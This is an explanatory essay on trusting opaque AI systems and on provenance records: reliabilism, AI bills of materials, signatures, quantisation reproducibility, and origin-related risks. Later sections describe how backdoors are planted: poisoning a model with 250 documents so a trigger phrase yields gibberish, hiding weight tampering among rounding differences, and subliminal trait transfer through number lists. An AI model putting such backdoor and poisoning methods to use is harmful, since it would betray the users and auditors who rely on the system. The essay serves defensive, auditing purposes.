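London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. The model was right about what happens to these patients under usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needs that care. Hospitals should therefore use a model only for tasks it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Hospitals should also run trials comparing the model with existing practice, and keep checking it afterwards.

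This is a strong argument against requiring explanations everywhere. But the asthma case shows that explanations can reveal a problem before it harms patients. Doctors who could read a similar model noticed the problem in advance. A trial of the new use might also have exposed it, but only after some patients had gone without the care they needed.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that the comparison with drugs has a weakness, because aspirin works the same way every year but many algorithms change as they receive new data. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how to build an algorithm.

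### Computational reliabilism

London's argument fits a general theory of knowledge called *reliabilism*. In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Similarly, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't make another good one likely.

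Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. According to their *computational reliabilism*, researchers have good grounds for believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma (2021) extended the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, using the example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff can reasonably believe that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even though they cannot follow its calculation.

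For Goldman, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody needs to know that it is. Durán and Formanek also want people to have reasons for thinking so, and they accept four kinds:

- *Verification and validation*. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- *Robustness analysis*. Researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they all give the same result. If only one does, the result may come from a quirk of that model.
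- *A history of successes and failures*. Programmers keep methods that have worked and drop those that have not.
- *Expert knowledge*. Specialists judge the system and its results, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Durán and Jongsma argue that an explanation needs support too. If a second program produces a heatmap to show why a model classified a mole as cancerous, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap. A third program that explained the second would need the same support. When researchers randomised a network's weights, some saliency maps hardly changed, which shows that this worry is realistic.

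But reliabilism has a similar difficulty. A method for checking reliability must itself be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where the chain of checks ends. In practice, both chains can end in a direct check. A hospital can compare predictions with what happened to its patients, and the bank can check a counterfactual explanation by running its network again.

Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a high test score is not enough to make a model reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rate the criminal's as more likely to show a criminal about 95 per cent of the time. Durán still rejects its classifications because they have no connection to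 what researchers know about crime, which depends on laws and social conditions as well as on individuals.

That is surely right, but it means the theory now relies on much more than counting correct answers. Durán now groups the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, including how people collected and prepared the data. The second is whether the system builds on established science, and the third is whether its results survive debate among scientists. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) add that the list is open and has no fixed ranking. This makes the theory flexible but gives a regulator little help in judging a system that does well on one indicator and badly on another.

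### The limits of a track record

A test supports conclusions only about cases like the ones in it. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 patients chosen at random from one hospital, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the model's error rate for such patients is below about 0.3 per cent. That figure may not hold at another hospital, or at the same one in five years.

Véliz and colleagues imagine a toxic factory that causes severe cancers in one postcode. A model learns, correctly, to treat doubtful scans from that postcode as serious. Then the factory closes, and the model starts to recommend operations that people don't need. The mistake is hard to spot, because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal it.

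Something like this may have happened to Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors, and Durán concludes that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. The Wilson Center's *Developing Trust in Black Box AI* instead attributes the system's failure mainly to its inability to give reasons when it disagreed with doctors. The two accounts are compatible, since disagreement alone doesn't show who was right, and without reasons the doctors had little basis for deciding.

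Reliabilism also has to specify how often a process must produce true beliefs to count as reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that this threshold should rise with the stakes. You can reasonably assume that your bank will be open on Saturday if a mistake would mean a small fine, but if a mistake would be disastrous, you should check first.

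They add that the assessment has to include the person using the system. One of their examples is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. Its map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so in a contaminated laboratory, an untrained officer who doesn't know this could form false beliefs from a map that a trained officer could read correctly.

The refused loan applicant has a different complaint. If 95 of every 100 refusals are correct, the bank gives the five people it wrongly refuses the same assurance as everyone else. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as providing "defeasible reasons", which further evidence can overturn. To overturn the bank's decision, the applicant has to know which facts it was based on, and she can't learn that from evidence that the network is usually right.

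Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability does not determine how doctors should act on its output. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the warning and think they are putting safety first.

Véliz and colleagues worry that a system's recommendation for chemotherapy could contain a hidden judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system instead rank several treatments, with their risks, so that the patient can choose. That would help, but someone still has to decide what to rank the treatments by. Developers can tell patients that they trained a model to maximise survival, for example, even if nobody can explain its individual recommendations.

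### Prediction without understanding

Scientists often want to know how something works as well as what will happen. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly reliable model and a perfectly faithful explanation of it are not enough to show them how something works.

They describe a chain with two links:

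f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the real process, h* is the model that predicts its outcomes, and g* is the explanation of the model. Scientists measure reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison includes information about how the real process produces its outcomes, so improving the scores cannot provide it.

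Suppose a model predicts storms perfectly from barometer readings. A faithful explanation of the model would be that the readings determine its predictions, but nobody could prevent a storm by moving the needle. Durán mentions a historical case, Ptolemy's model of the planets, which made accurate predictions though it was wrong about how they move.

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists then need to support with theory, experiments or evidence from similar systems. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) likewise finds that the understanding astronomers gain from machine learning depends on existing models that are not opaque. This argument matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a model's explanation to choose a treatment, but less to a hospital that needs only a correct diagnosis, and Oh and Jin accept reliabilism for predictions.

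### Trusting the people behind the system

In 2021 the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argued that trust in the moral sense requires more than reliability. Suppose a client who cares about climate change gives her savings to a broker, who earns a good return by investing in coal. The broker has been competent, but the client may still feel betrayed. Von Eschenbach concluded that to trust someone we need some idea of how and why they will act, and that a black box gives us none.

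*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) replies that people are opaque too. It describes a hypothetical opaque military system that has worked as intended in every test, and argues that at least three of the four kinds of trust that the researchers Malle and Ullman distinguish are possible for such a system.

Both sides have a point, because the broker example is about a person's choice of goals. Although a neural network has no loyalty to its users that it could betray, the people who chose its data and purpose can betray them. Von Eschenbach similarly argued that a patient trusts her doctor, who trusts the technicians, and that the AI is one part of that arrangement. If so, it matters who built the system and what they did.

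### Provenance as a separate ground

A patient can rely on a drug's trial results only if her dose contains the substance that the researchers tested. In 2008 the US drugs regulator linked dozens of deaths to contaminated heparin, a blood thinner that doctors had used successfully for decades. That record did not apply to the contaminated vials, because someone in the supply chain had added a cheaper substance that the standard tests did not detect.

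Other industries also keep records of where things came from and who handled them. These records answer different questions from tests:

| Record | What it can establish | What needs a test or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Food label and batch number | The declared ingredients, the producer, and which packets to recall | Whether a packet contains salmonella |
| Chain of custody for a blood sample | Whose blood it is, and who has handled it | How much alcohol it contains |
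| Papers for an aircraft part | Who made it, and how many flights it has made | Whether it has a crack |

An aircraft part's service record is the clearest example of evidence that no test can replace. Regulators limit how many flights some engine parts can make, because metal weakens with use and can fail suddenly. An inspector can check a turbine disc for cracks but cannot tell how many flights it has made. Without the record, an airline may have to scrap a disc that looks perfect.

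Provenance can support four kinds of conclusion about an AI system. Suppose auditors test version 3 of the bank's network and the bank then installs version 4. A record of the system's *identity* would show that the auditors had tested a different model. Evidence of *integrity* would show whether anyone had altered version 3 since the audit. A record of *responsibility* would name the people who trained and approved it. If a software company later found a fault in a component it had supplied to forty banks, records of where each bank had used it would show which systems to *recall*. None of these records would show how well the model performs.

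Identity and integrity matter largely because they show which model the test results belong to. In this respect provenance is an aid to testing, but it also provides evidence where testing is weak. Suppose a dishonest developer trains the bank's network to approve anyone whose application contains a particular six-digit number. Auditors who tried 10,000 random numbers would have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Knowing who trained the network, and who could have altered it, would give them a better idea of whether to worry.

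Some questions about a model's origin have nothing to do with its performance. A model trained on medical records that its developers stole could still diagnose every patient correctly, so a hospital could not discover the theft by measuring the model's accuracy.

Supporters of reliabilism have their own reasons to want such records. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most people cannot assess an AI system themselves and must rely on independent certifiers. They say these certifiers need a *construction model*, which lists the system's main elements, how these interact, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. *Design publicity of black box algorithms* (Ferrario, 2022) proposes making the design of medical systems public to help justify their use. The Wilson Center makes a similar case for disclosing how companies design, train and monitor their models, and observes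 that there is no technical obstacle to doing so.

A provenance label can be false, so provenance justifies trust only as far as someone can check it. Durán warns that even complete documentation would not guarantee that people understand the code, and would not capture the informal judgements and disagreements that shaped it.

### Why a history is not a reason

Suppose the bank's network accepts one applicant and refuses another on the same day. Both decisions come from a network that the same engineers trained on the same past loans, so its provenance cannot explain why the decisions differ. The difference comes from the applicants' data and how the network processes it.

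Provenance can still give an applicant grounds to ask for a review, for example if she is self-employed and hardly any of the past loans went to self-employed people. But even a complete record would not explain the refusal. With the original data, the code and the random starting weights, the bank could train the network again on the same kind of computer and get the same 5,569 numbers, but that would not make them any easier to interpret.

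## What do records of provenance and dependencies contain, and how can they be checked?

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that helps nurses decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. A nurse types in a patient's symptoms, and the tool suggests a level of urgency. The software company that sells the tool built it from several components:

| Component | What it came from |
|---|---|
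| Base model | A general language model whose weights anyone may download |
| Training set | Notes from archive A, a public collection of emergency records, and archive B, the hospital's own past records, which nurses labelled by urgency |
| Test set | 500 labelled notes from the same two archives, which the company kept out of the training set |
| Tuned model | The base model, which the company trained further on the training set |
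| Compressed model | The tuned model, which a contractor shrank to fit the hospital's computers |
| Retrieval database | The hospital's treatment guidelines and 2,000 example cases from archive A, which the tool searches for passages to add to the model's input |
| Triage tool | The compressed model, the retrieval database and ordinary software |

The company's engineers may know all this, but the hospital can use it only if they write it down in a form others can check. A useful record covers the tool's *dependencies* (the components it needs to work) and their *lineage* (the earlier models and datasets they came from).

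### From questionnaires to parts lists

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic parts. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, how they collected and cleaned the data, and what people should not use it for. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, which describe a model's intended uses, its known weaknesses and how well it performs for different groups of people.

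These documents can contain facts that a list of files wouldn't show, for example that archive A includes very few children. But developers usually write them by hand about their own work, and *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can guarantee such a card is complete or accurate. A program also can't easily search thousands of pages of prose for every model that used archive A.

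In 2013 the web standards body W3C published a more formal system called PROV. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a dataset or a file. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a training run. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program responsible for something. In these terms, the tuned model is an entity produced by a training run, which is an activity. The run used two other entities, the base model and the training set, and the software company was the agent responsible. A program can follow these links from the finished tool back to the archives, or from an archive forward to everything made from it. PROV is general enough to describe a weather map or a language model, so each project has to add its own terms for things like training sets.

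Software companies developed a third kind of record, the *software bill of materials* (SBOM), which lists a program's components and shows how they fit together. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, an organisation can search its SBOMs to find which of its systems contain that component. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its partners recommend 17 fields in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer and licence. The other nine describe the SBOM itself, including who made it and with which tool.

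CISA wants these lists to be complete enough that an organisation can conclude a flaw does not affect it if the faulty component isn't listed. A missing entry is dangerous because it can lead the organisation to conclude wrongly that it is unaffected.

Most SBOMs use one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. Both now have fields for models and datasets, and an SBOM that uses them is called an *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) or an SBOM for AI. An AIBOM is harder to check than an ordinary SBOM. A scanner can often find an unlisted software library because the library's code is in the program. Archive A only influenced the tuned model's weights, and no comparably dependable scan would find it there.

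*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that an AIBOM refer to each dataset and include a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so the AIBOM need not contain the data itself. The hospital could then show auditors which version of archive B the company used without giving patients' notes to everyone who reads the AIBOM.

### The G7's seven clusters

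In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidelines on what an SBOM for AI should include. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group sorted its "minimum elements" into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself: its author, date, version, format and signature, the tool that made it, and how components depend on each other |
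| System-level properties | 9 | The system as a whole: its producer, components, intended application, and how data moves through it |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, licence, fingerprint, architecture, training methods, limitations and lineage |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's content, origin, sensitivity, licence, fingerprint, statistics, and any dataset it came from |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
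| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security measurements, and operational ones such as uptime and response time |

These add up to 50 elements, though Friedman and Leiserson (2026) count 48 in *Driving AI Transparency*. The selection reflects the agencies' interest in cybersecurity. The performance cluster covers how often the triage tool is available and how fast it responds, but no element specifically records how often the tool judges urgency correctly. That figure might appear only in a model card that the AIBOM links to.

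In a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum standard. The G7 agencies say that the elements are not mandatory, and some of the elements are vague. Two companies could fill in "security controls" with answers that no program could compare.

Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter set of fields, which they call foundational, alongside a full SBOM for the ordinary software. Each dataset has nine: name, version or date, location, a fingerprint or similar integrity check, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator and supporting documents. The nine fields for each model are much the same, but include identifiers and lineage instead of location and sensitivity. They set aside five more fields as valuable but too hard to standardise yet: each dataset's original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing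 history, and the role each model plays in the system.

A company is more likely to fill in 18 well-defined fields than 50 vague ones. But postponing dataset lineage causes problems when someone withdraws a dataset.

Friedman and Leiserson also want companies to record gaps as *known unknowns*. If the AIBOM's entry for the base model's training data is blank, the hospital can't tell whether nobody knows what the data was, the developer refuses to say, or someone forgot to fill it in. They expect many such gaps, because the developers of the most widely used commercial models often treat their training data as a trade secret.

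In its guidance, CISA also asks authors to state whether they don't know something or are withholding it. This distinction helps a buyer. If the company is withholding the information, the hospital can make disclosure a condition of the contract, which wouldn't work if the company never had the information.

### Withdrawing a dataset

Suppose the publisher of archive A withdraws it after learning that one clinic had no permission to share its patients' notes. To find out what this affects, a program can mark archive A, then mark everything that came directly from a marked component, and repeat until it finds nothing new:

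1. The training set, the test set and the retrieval database all contain notes from archive A.
2. The tuned model came from the training set, and the triage tool uses the retrieval database.
3. The compressed model came from the tuned model.

The program stops there, because the only thing made from the compressed model is the triage tool, which it has already marked. The base model, archive B, the guidelines and the ordinary software are unaffected.

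Each affected component needs a different remedy. The company can delete the 2,000 example cases from the retrieval database and rebuild its index. It can remove archive A's notes from the training set if it recorded which archive each note came from. But it can't delete the notes' contribution from the tuned model's weights, so the dependable remedy is to train the base model again on the remaining notes and have the contractor compress the result. The company also has to replace part of the test set and rerun the test, because the hospital bought the tool on the strength of an accuracy figure that came partly from the withdrawn notes.

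This trace relies on the links between datasets. If the AIBOM had only Friedman and Leiserson's foundational fields, it would name the training set and its supplier but might not link the set to archive A, so a search for "archive A" could miss the tuned model. Friedman and Leiserson are right that lineage is hard to record for a dataset scraped from thousands of websites. But the triage tool's training set has only two sources, and the hospital should insist that the record include both.

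The G7 list includes an element for datasets derived from other datasets, but no separate element for linking a model to the data it was trained on. A dataset's description can mention that it was used for fine-tuning, which is enough if the system contains only one fine-tuned model. If it contains five, the hospital may not know which to replace. Version 3.0 of the SPDX format has a "trained on" relationship for this purpose, so the company could record the link even though the G7 agencies don't specifically ask for it.

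The record also has to be updated when the tool changes. If the hospital changes its guidelines every week, an AIBOM from January won't describe the retrieval database in March. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every software version or update. But Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that even a good AIBOM cannot fully capture the state of a changing system at a particular moment. A trace also doesn't show whether archive A made the tool's advice better or worse.

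### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The trace is only as reliable as the record, so the hospital needs ways to check that the record matches the files and came from the right people.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters, whether the file is one word or a trillion-word dataset. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hospital calculates the hash of its model file and it matches the one in the AIBOM, the hospital can be confident that its file is identical to the one the AIBOM describes.

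But an attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the hash in the AIBOM. A *digital signature* prevents this. The software company keeps one number secret, its private key, and publishes another, its public key. As *Sentry* (2025) describes for the signing system Sigstore, the signer calculates the file's hash and signs the hash, because it is much shorter than the file.

An older method called RSA shows how this works with small numbers. Suppose the company's private key is 27 and it publishes the numbers 3 and 55. If the file's hash is 8, the company calculates the signature by dividing 8²⁷ by 55 and taking the remainder, which is 2. Anyone can check the signature by calculating 2³, which is 8, the same as the hash. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 9, the check fails, and the attacker can't make a new signature without the private key. With numbers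 this small, anybody could work out the key, so real RSA uses numbers hundreds of digits long.

An *attestation* is a signed statement that a named party did a stated thing to a stated file. For example, the company might sign a statement that it trained the base model on a training set to produce a tuned model, identifying each of the three by its hash. A chain of such statements can connect the archives to the finished tool, because the output hash of each step should match an input hash of the next. If they don't match, someone has changed a file between the steps or left a step out.

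| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hash matches | The file is identical to the one in the record | Who made the file, and how |
| The signature is valid | Someone with the private key signed exactly this file | Whether the file is safe, and whether a thief had the key |
| The attestation is valid | Someone with the private key made this statement | Whether the statement is true |
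| Repeating the step gives the same file | The stated inputs and method really produce it | Whether the inputs were any good |

A valid signature doesn't show that a statement is true. If the company attests that it never used archive A, every hash and signature can be valid even though the training set is full of archive A's notes. CISA makes the same distinction for SBOMs. The author's signature assures the hospital that the SBOM hasn't been altered since the author made it, but the hospital needs other methods to check that the contents are accurate and complete. The company's signature does make it hard for the company to deny later that it made the claim, which could matter in court.

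Developers already sign models. A language model usually consists of many files, including its weights, its settings and the data used to split text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which a developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list, so nobody can swap a file unnoticed. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used this standard since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has adopted it too.

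A signature protects the hospital only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that organisations still had to set up this check by hand on the systems that download models.

### Can anyone rebuild the file?

Developers usually sign a model's original weights, but many people download a compressed copy that someone else made. This compression, called *quantisation*, replaces precise weights with small whole numbers. A program divides the weights into blocks and chooses a scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, for example, the program stores the weight 0.42 as 4, and the model later uses 0.4.

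The contractor who compressed the hospital's model can sign the result. But *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest contractor can sign a sabotaged file just as validly. A buyer who doesn't want to trust the contractor can compress the original again and compare the hashes. This works only if two honest people who compress the same model get exactly the same file.

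Running the same compression program on two computers often produces files with different hashes, because computers round numbers differently. Some combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once at the end, while others round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. It gets 0.0088 if it rounds once, but 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61. A difference like this can make the program choose another scale for a block, which changes the file and therefore its hash.

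Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None contained all the information needed to rebuild a file exactly. All lacked a description of the computer and software settings used for compression, and GGUF has no field for them. Only 19 included the release number of the compression program.

Some of these files can be rebuilt once the missing settings are supplied. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed most of the other inputs and tried to reproduce their files. Using only the published information, they couldn't reproduce any file in a common 4-bit format. After supplying the missing rounding setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing different parts of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files, bit for bit, on the type of processor found in most PCs, and five of eight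 on Arm processors. One rounding setting gave the same result on all the computers they tested, and it raised the model's perplexity by only 0.06 per cent.

Publishers could easily fix much of this by recording a few more facts. The alternative is to accept files that differ slightly from the rebuilt version, but an attacker could hide changes among those differences. Liu and Tsai estimate that evenly spread changes to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, or 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion, could pass as ordinary rounding differences. Changes aimed at particular words could escape their statistical test entirely.

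Even an exact rebuild proves only that the contractor compressed the model honestly. If the company had already sabotaged the tuned model, the compressed model would be sabotaged too, and the hashes would still match.

### Records made during training

Repeating a large training run just to check an attestation would cost far more than compressing a model again. Vandendriessche and colleagues instead propose that a neutral party run the training and make the record at the same time. In their prototype, AIBoMGen:

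1. a developer uploads the data, the base model and the settings, but cannot run any other code;
2. the platform trains the model in an isolated environment, following a fixed procedure;
3. it calculates hashes of the inputs and outputs, writes an attestation that links them, and produces an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format;
4. it signs both records with its own key, so that anyone with the public key can check them.

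Making the AIBOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average. This was 2.9 per cent of the total time for the shortest jobs, which took about 13 seconds, and under 0.2 per cent for the longest, which took almost four minutes. These jobs were very small and ran on a single computer. A hash has to cover every byte, so hashing a terabyte of data at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes, though training on that much data would take far longer.

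The bigger drawback is that the platform lets developers run only approved procedures for simple classification and prediction tasks. The software company couldn't use it to train a language model unless someone added a procedure for that. But this restriction also makes the record credible, since a developer who could run any code could falsify it.

Other projects use special hardware that signs a statement about which program it ran, which could let developers run their own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues avoided such hardware because it adds expense, ties users to particular machines and has had its own security flaws, but they suggest adding it later.

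With AIBoMGen, the hospital no longer has to rely on the software company's account of how it trained the model, but it does have to trust the platform's operator. Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge that the platform would not detect data that is valid in form but biased or malicious. For example, if archive A contained deliberately wrong urgency levels, AIBoMGen would record the dataset's hash correctly but would not detect that the levels were wrong.

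*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al., 2025) covers more of a system's life cycle. It links separate signed records for datasets, training code, weights, settings and the software that runs the finished model. If someone discovers a flaw in a library the company used for training, a program could follow the links to the tuned model and then to the triage tool.

Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks, and rate their own framework best on all of them. They compare only features, and don't report any attacks or measurements of overhead. The comparison overstates TAIBOM's ability to detect *data poisoning*, in which someone plants harmful examples in a training set. A changed hash would reveal examples added after the dataset's owner signed it, but not ones that were already there. The comparison also underrates CycloneDX, since AIBoMGen shows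 that developers can combine that format with signatures and attestations.

If a component turns out to be bad, someone has to revoke the attestations that depend on it. Safronov and colleagues leave the procedure for this to future work, but the hospital would need it once archive A was withdrawn.

They also suggest signing only samples of very large datasets to save time. This weakens the protection considerably. If someone alters m of a dataset's N blocks and a checker examines k blocks at random, the chance of catching the change is about

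1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

If 100 blocks in a million have been altered, checking 1,000 at random gives a less than 10 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 30,000 checks. A hash of the complete dataset would reveal even a single changed letter.

### Turning records into explanations

People can also keep records of individual decisions. When the triage tool assesses a patient, it could log which version of the model it ran, which measurements it received, which guideline passages it retrieved and which nurse entered the data. *Provenance documentation to enable explainable and trustworthy AI* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on using such records to make AI explainable. It describes provenance as a record of who, what, when and where.

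A team at King's College London and the University of Southampton built a system that writes explanations from provenance records. According to King's College London, the researchers worked with the UK's data protection regulator and aimed to meet the GDPR's rules on explaining automated decisions. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and applies it to simulated decisions about credit cards and school places. A program turns the log of a decision into a PROV record, searches it for the facts an explanation needs, and inserts them into a sentence that experts have drafted in advance. The team chose fixed sentence patterns over a language model because a legally required explanation must not contain invented facts.

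The engineers, three of the people who had designed the method, needed about two hours per sentence for the school explanations, which had 12 sentences. The credit card explanations took 6.5 hours per sentence, but that figure includes some work on the underlying software. Neither figure includes the time needed to connect the system to a real bank or school authority. Twelve staff members at a credit agency and a school admissions team gave very favourable feedback. The paper does not report any tests with applicants or parents.

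One of the credit explanations has the form "Your credit score was impacted by your salary and a late payment", with a link to each record. An applicant could use it to discover that the late payment belonged to someone else. But the search that produces this sentence collects every credit record from which the decision was derived. If a neural network calculated the score, the log would show that it had received the salary, not whether the salary made any difference. It would be accurate to say "We used your salary and a late payment", but the log can't support the word "impacted". For a black-box model, such records therefore meet only half of what the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling requires, because they show which data the company used but not how.

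The school explanations can give the actual reason for a refusal, because the authority allocates places by published criteria. For example, the record might show that a child lived 1.4 miles from the school and that the last place went to a child who lived 1.1 miles away. The hospital's log could at least show that the tool had read yesterday's blood pressure instead of today's, which is a good reason to run it again with the right figure.

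## What does a system's origin reveal about its behaviour, and what does it miss?

A component's origin can sometimes be a sign of a problem that ordinary tests and inspection would miss, but provenance records cannot show how well the triage tool works.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. The popular image generator Stable Diffusion was among the models trained on it, and Stability AI, the company behind the generator, funded the list's development, according to 404 Media.

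Some of the links in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory used hashes to find images that child-protection organisations already knew about. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) adds that the team checked only part of the dataset. The team found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside reviewers confirmed about a third of them. That is roughly one link in 1.7 million, so a random sample of 10,000 images would have had a 0.6 per cent chance of including one.

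People could trace the problem to Stable Diffusion because its use of the dataset was public. According to Fortune (2023), the Observatory asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. Thiel also wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the dataset returned in 2024 with thousands of links removed. Removing the links did not change models already trained on the dataset.

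As with stolen medical records, the images were a problem however well the models worked. How readily a model would produce abusive images was a separate question, and Thiel was concerned about particular versions partly because of how people were using them.

### When a few documents are enough

A tiny part of a dataset can also change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 harmful documents could make a model write gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in its input. The same number worked in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

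A developer's claim that 99.9 per cent of its data comes from trusted sources is therefore worth little. In a dataset of 260 million documents, the other 0.1 per cent would be 260,000, a thousand times as many as the attack needed. A buyer learns more by asking who was able to add documents.

### Traits hidden in numbers

Someone who came across one of those 250 documents would at least see the gibberish. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure. Researchers:

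1. tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers;
2. discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators;
3. train a "student", usually a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers;
4. ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student never receives the instruction about cats, but it often ends up naming cats much more than before. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments where the animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

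The numbers can carry the preference because a network uses the same weights for many purposes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087". To simplify, suppose one weight affects both. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises that weight, so the teacher writes "087" more often. Training a copy of the original model on the teacher's numbers raises the same weight in the copy, because a higher weight makes "087" more likely, so the copy starts to favour owls too. In a model that started from different random weights, "087" might share a weight with something else.

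Lineage can therefore be informative when the data is not. Suppose the software company had a chatbot write 10,000 practice cases about burns and broken bones to train the triage tool, then learned that the chatbot plays down chest pain in women. Nobody could find that fault by reading cases about burns and broken bones. But if the chatbot and the tool share a base model, the company has a reason to test the tool on women with chest pain. The evidence for such a risk is indirect, since most of the detailed experiments concern models' favourite animals.

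A shared base model makes transfer more likely but isn't essential. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students on teachers' numbers under different settings. They compared them with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers:

| Teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than every control did | Median increase among those students (percentage points) |
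|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect was usually small between unrelated models, and the strongest results between such models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. But small models are also commonly trained on a teacher's probabilities for each next token. With that method, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's model. A developer therefore cannot rule out transfer just because two models have different origins.

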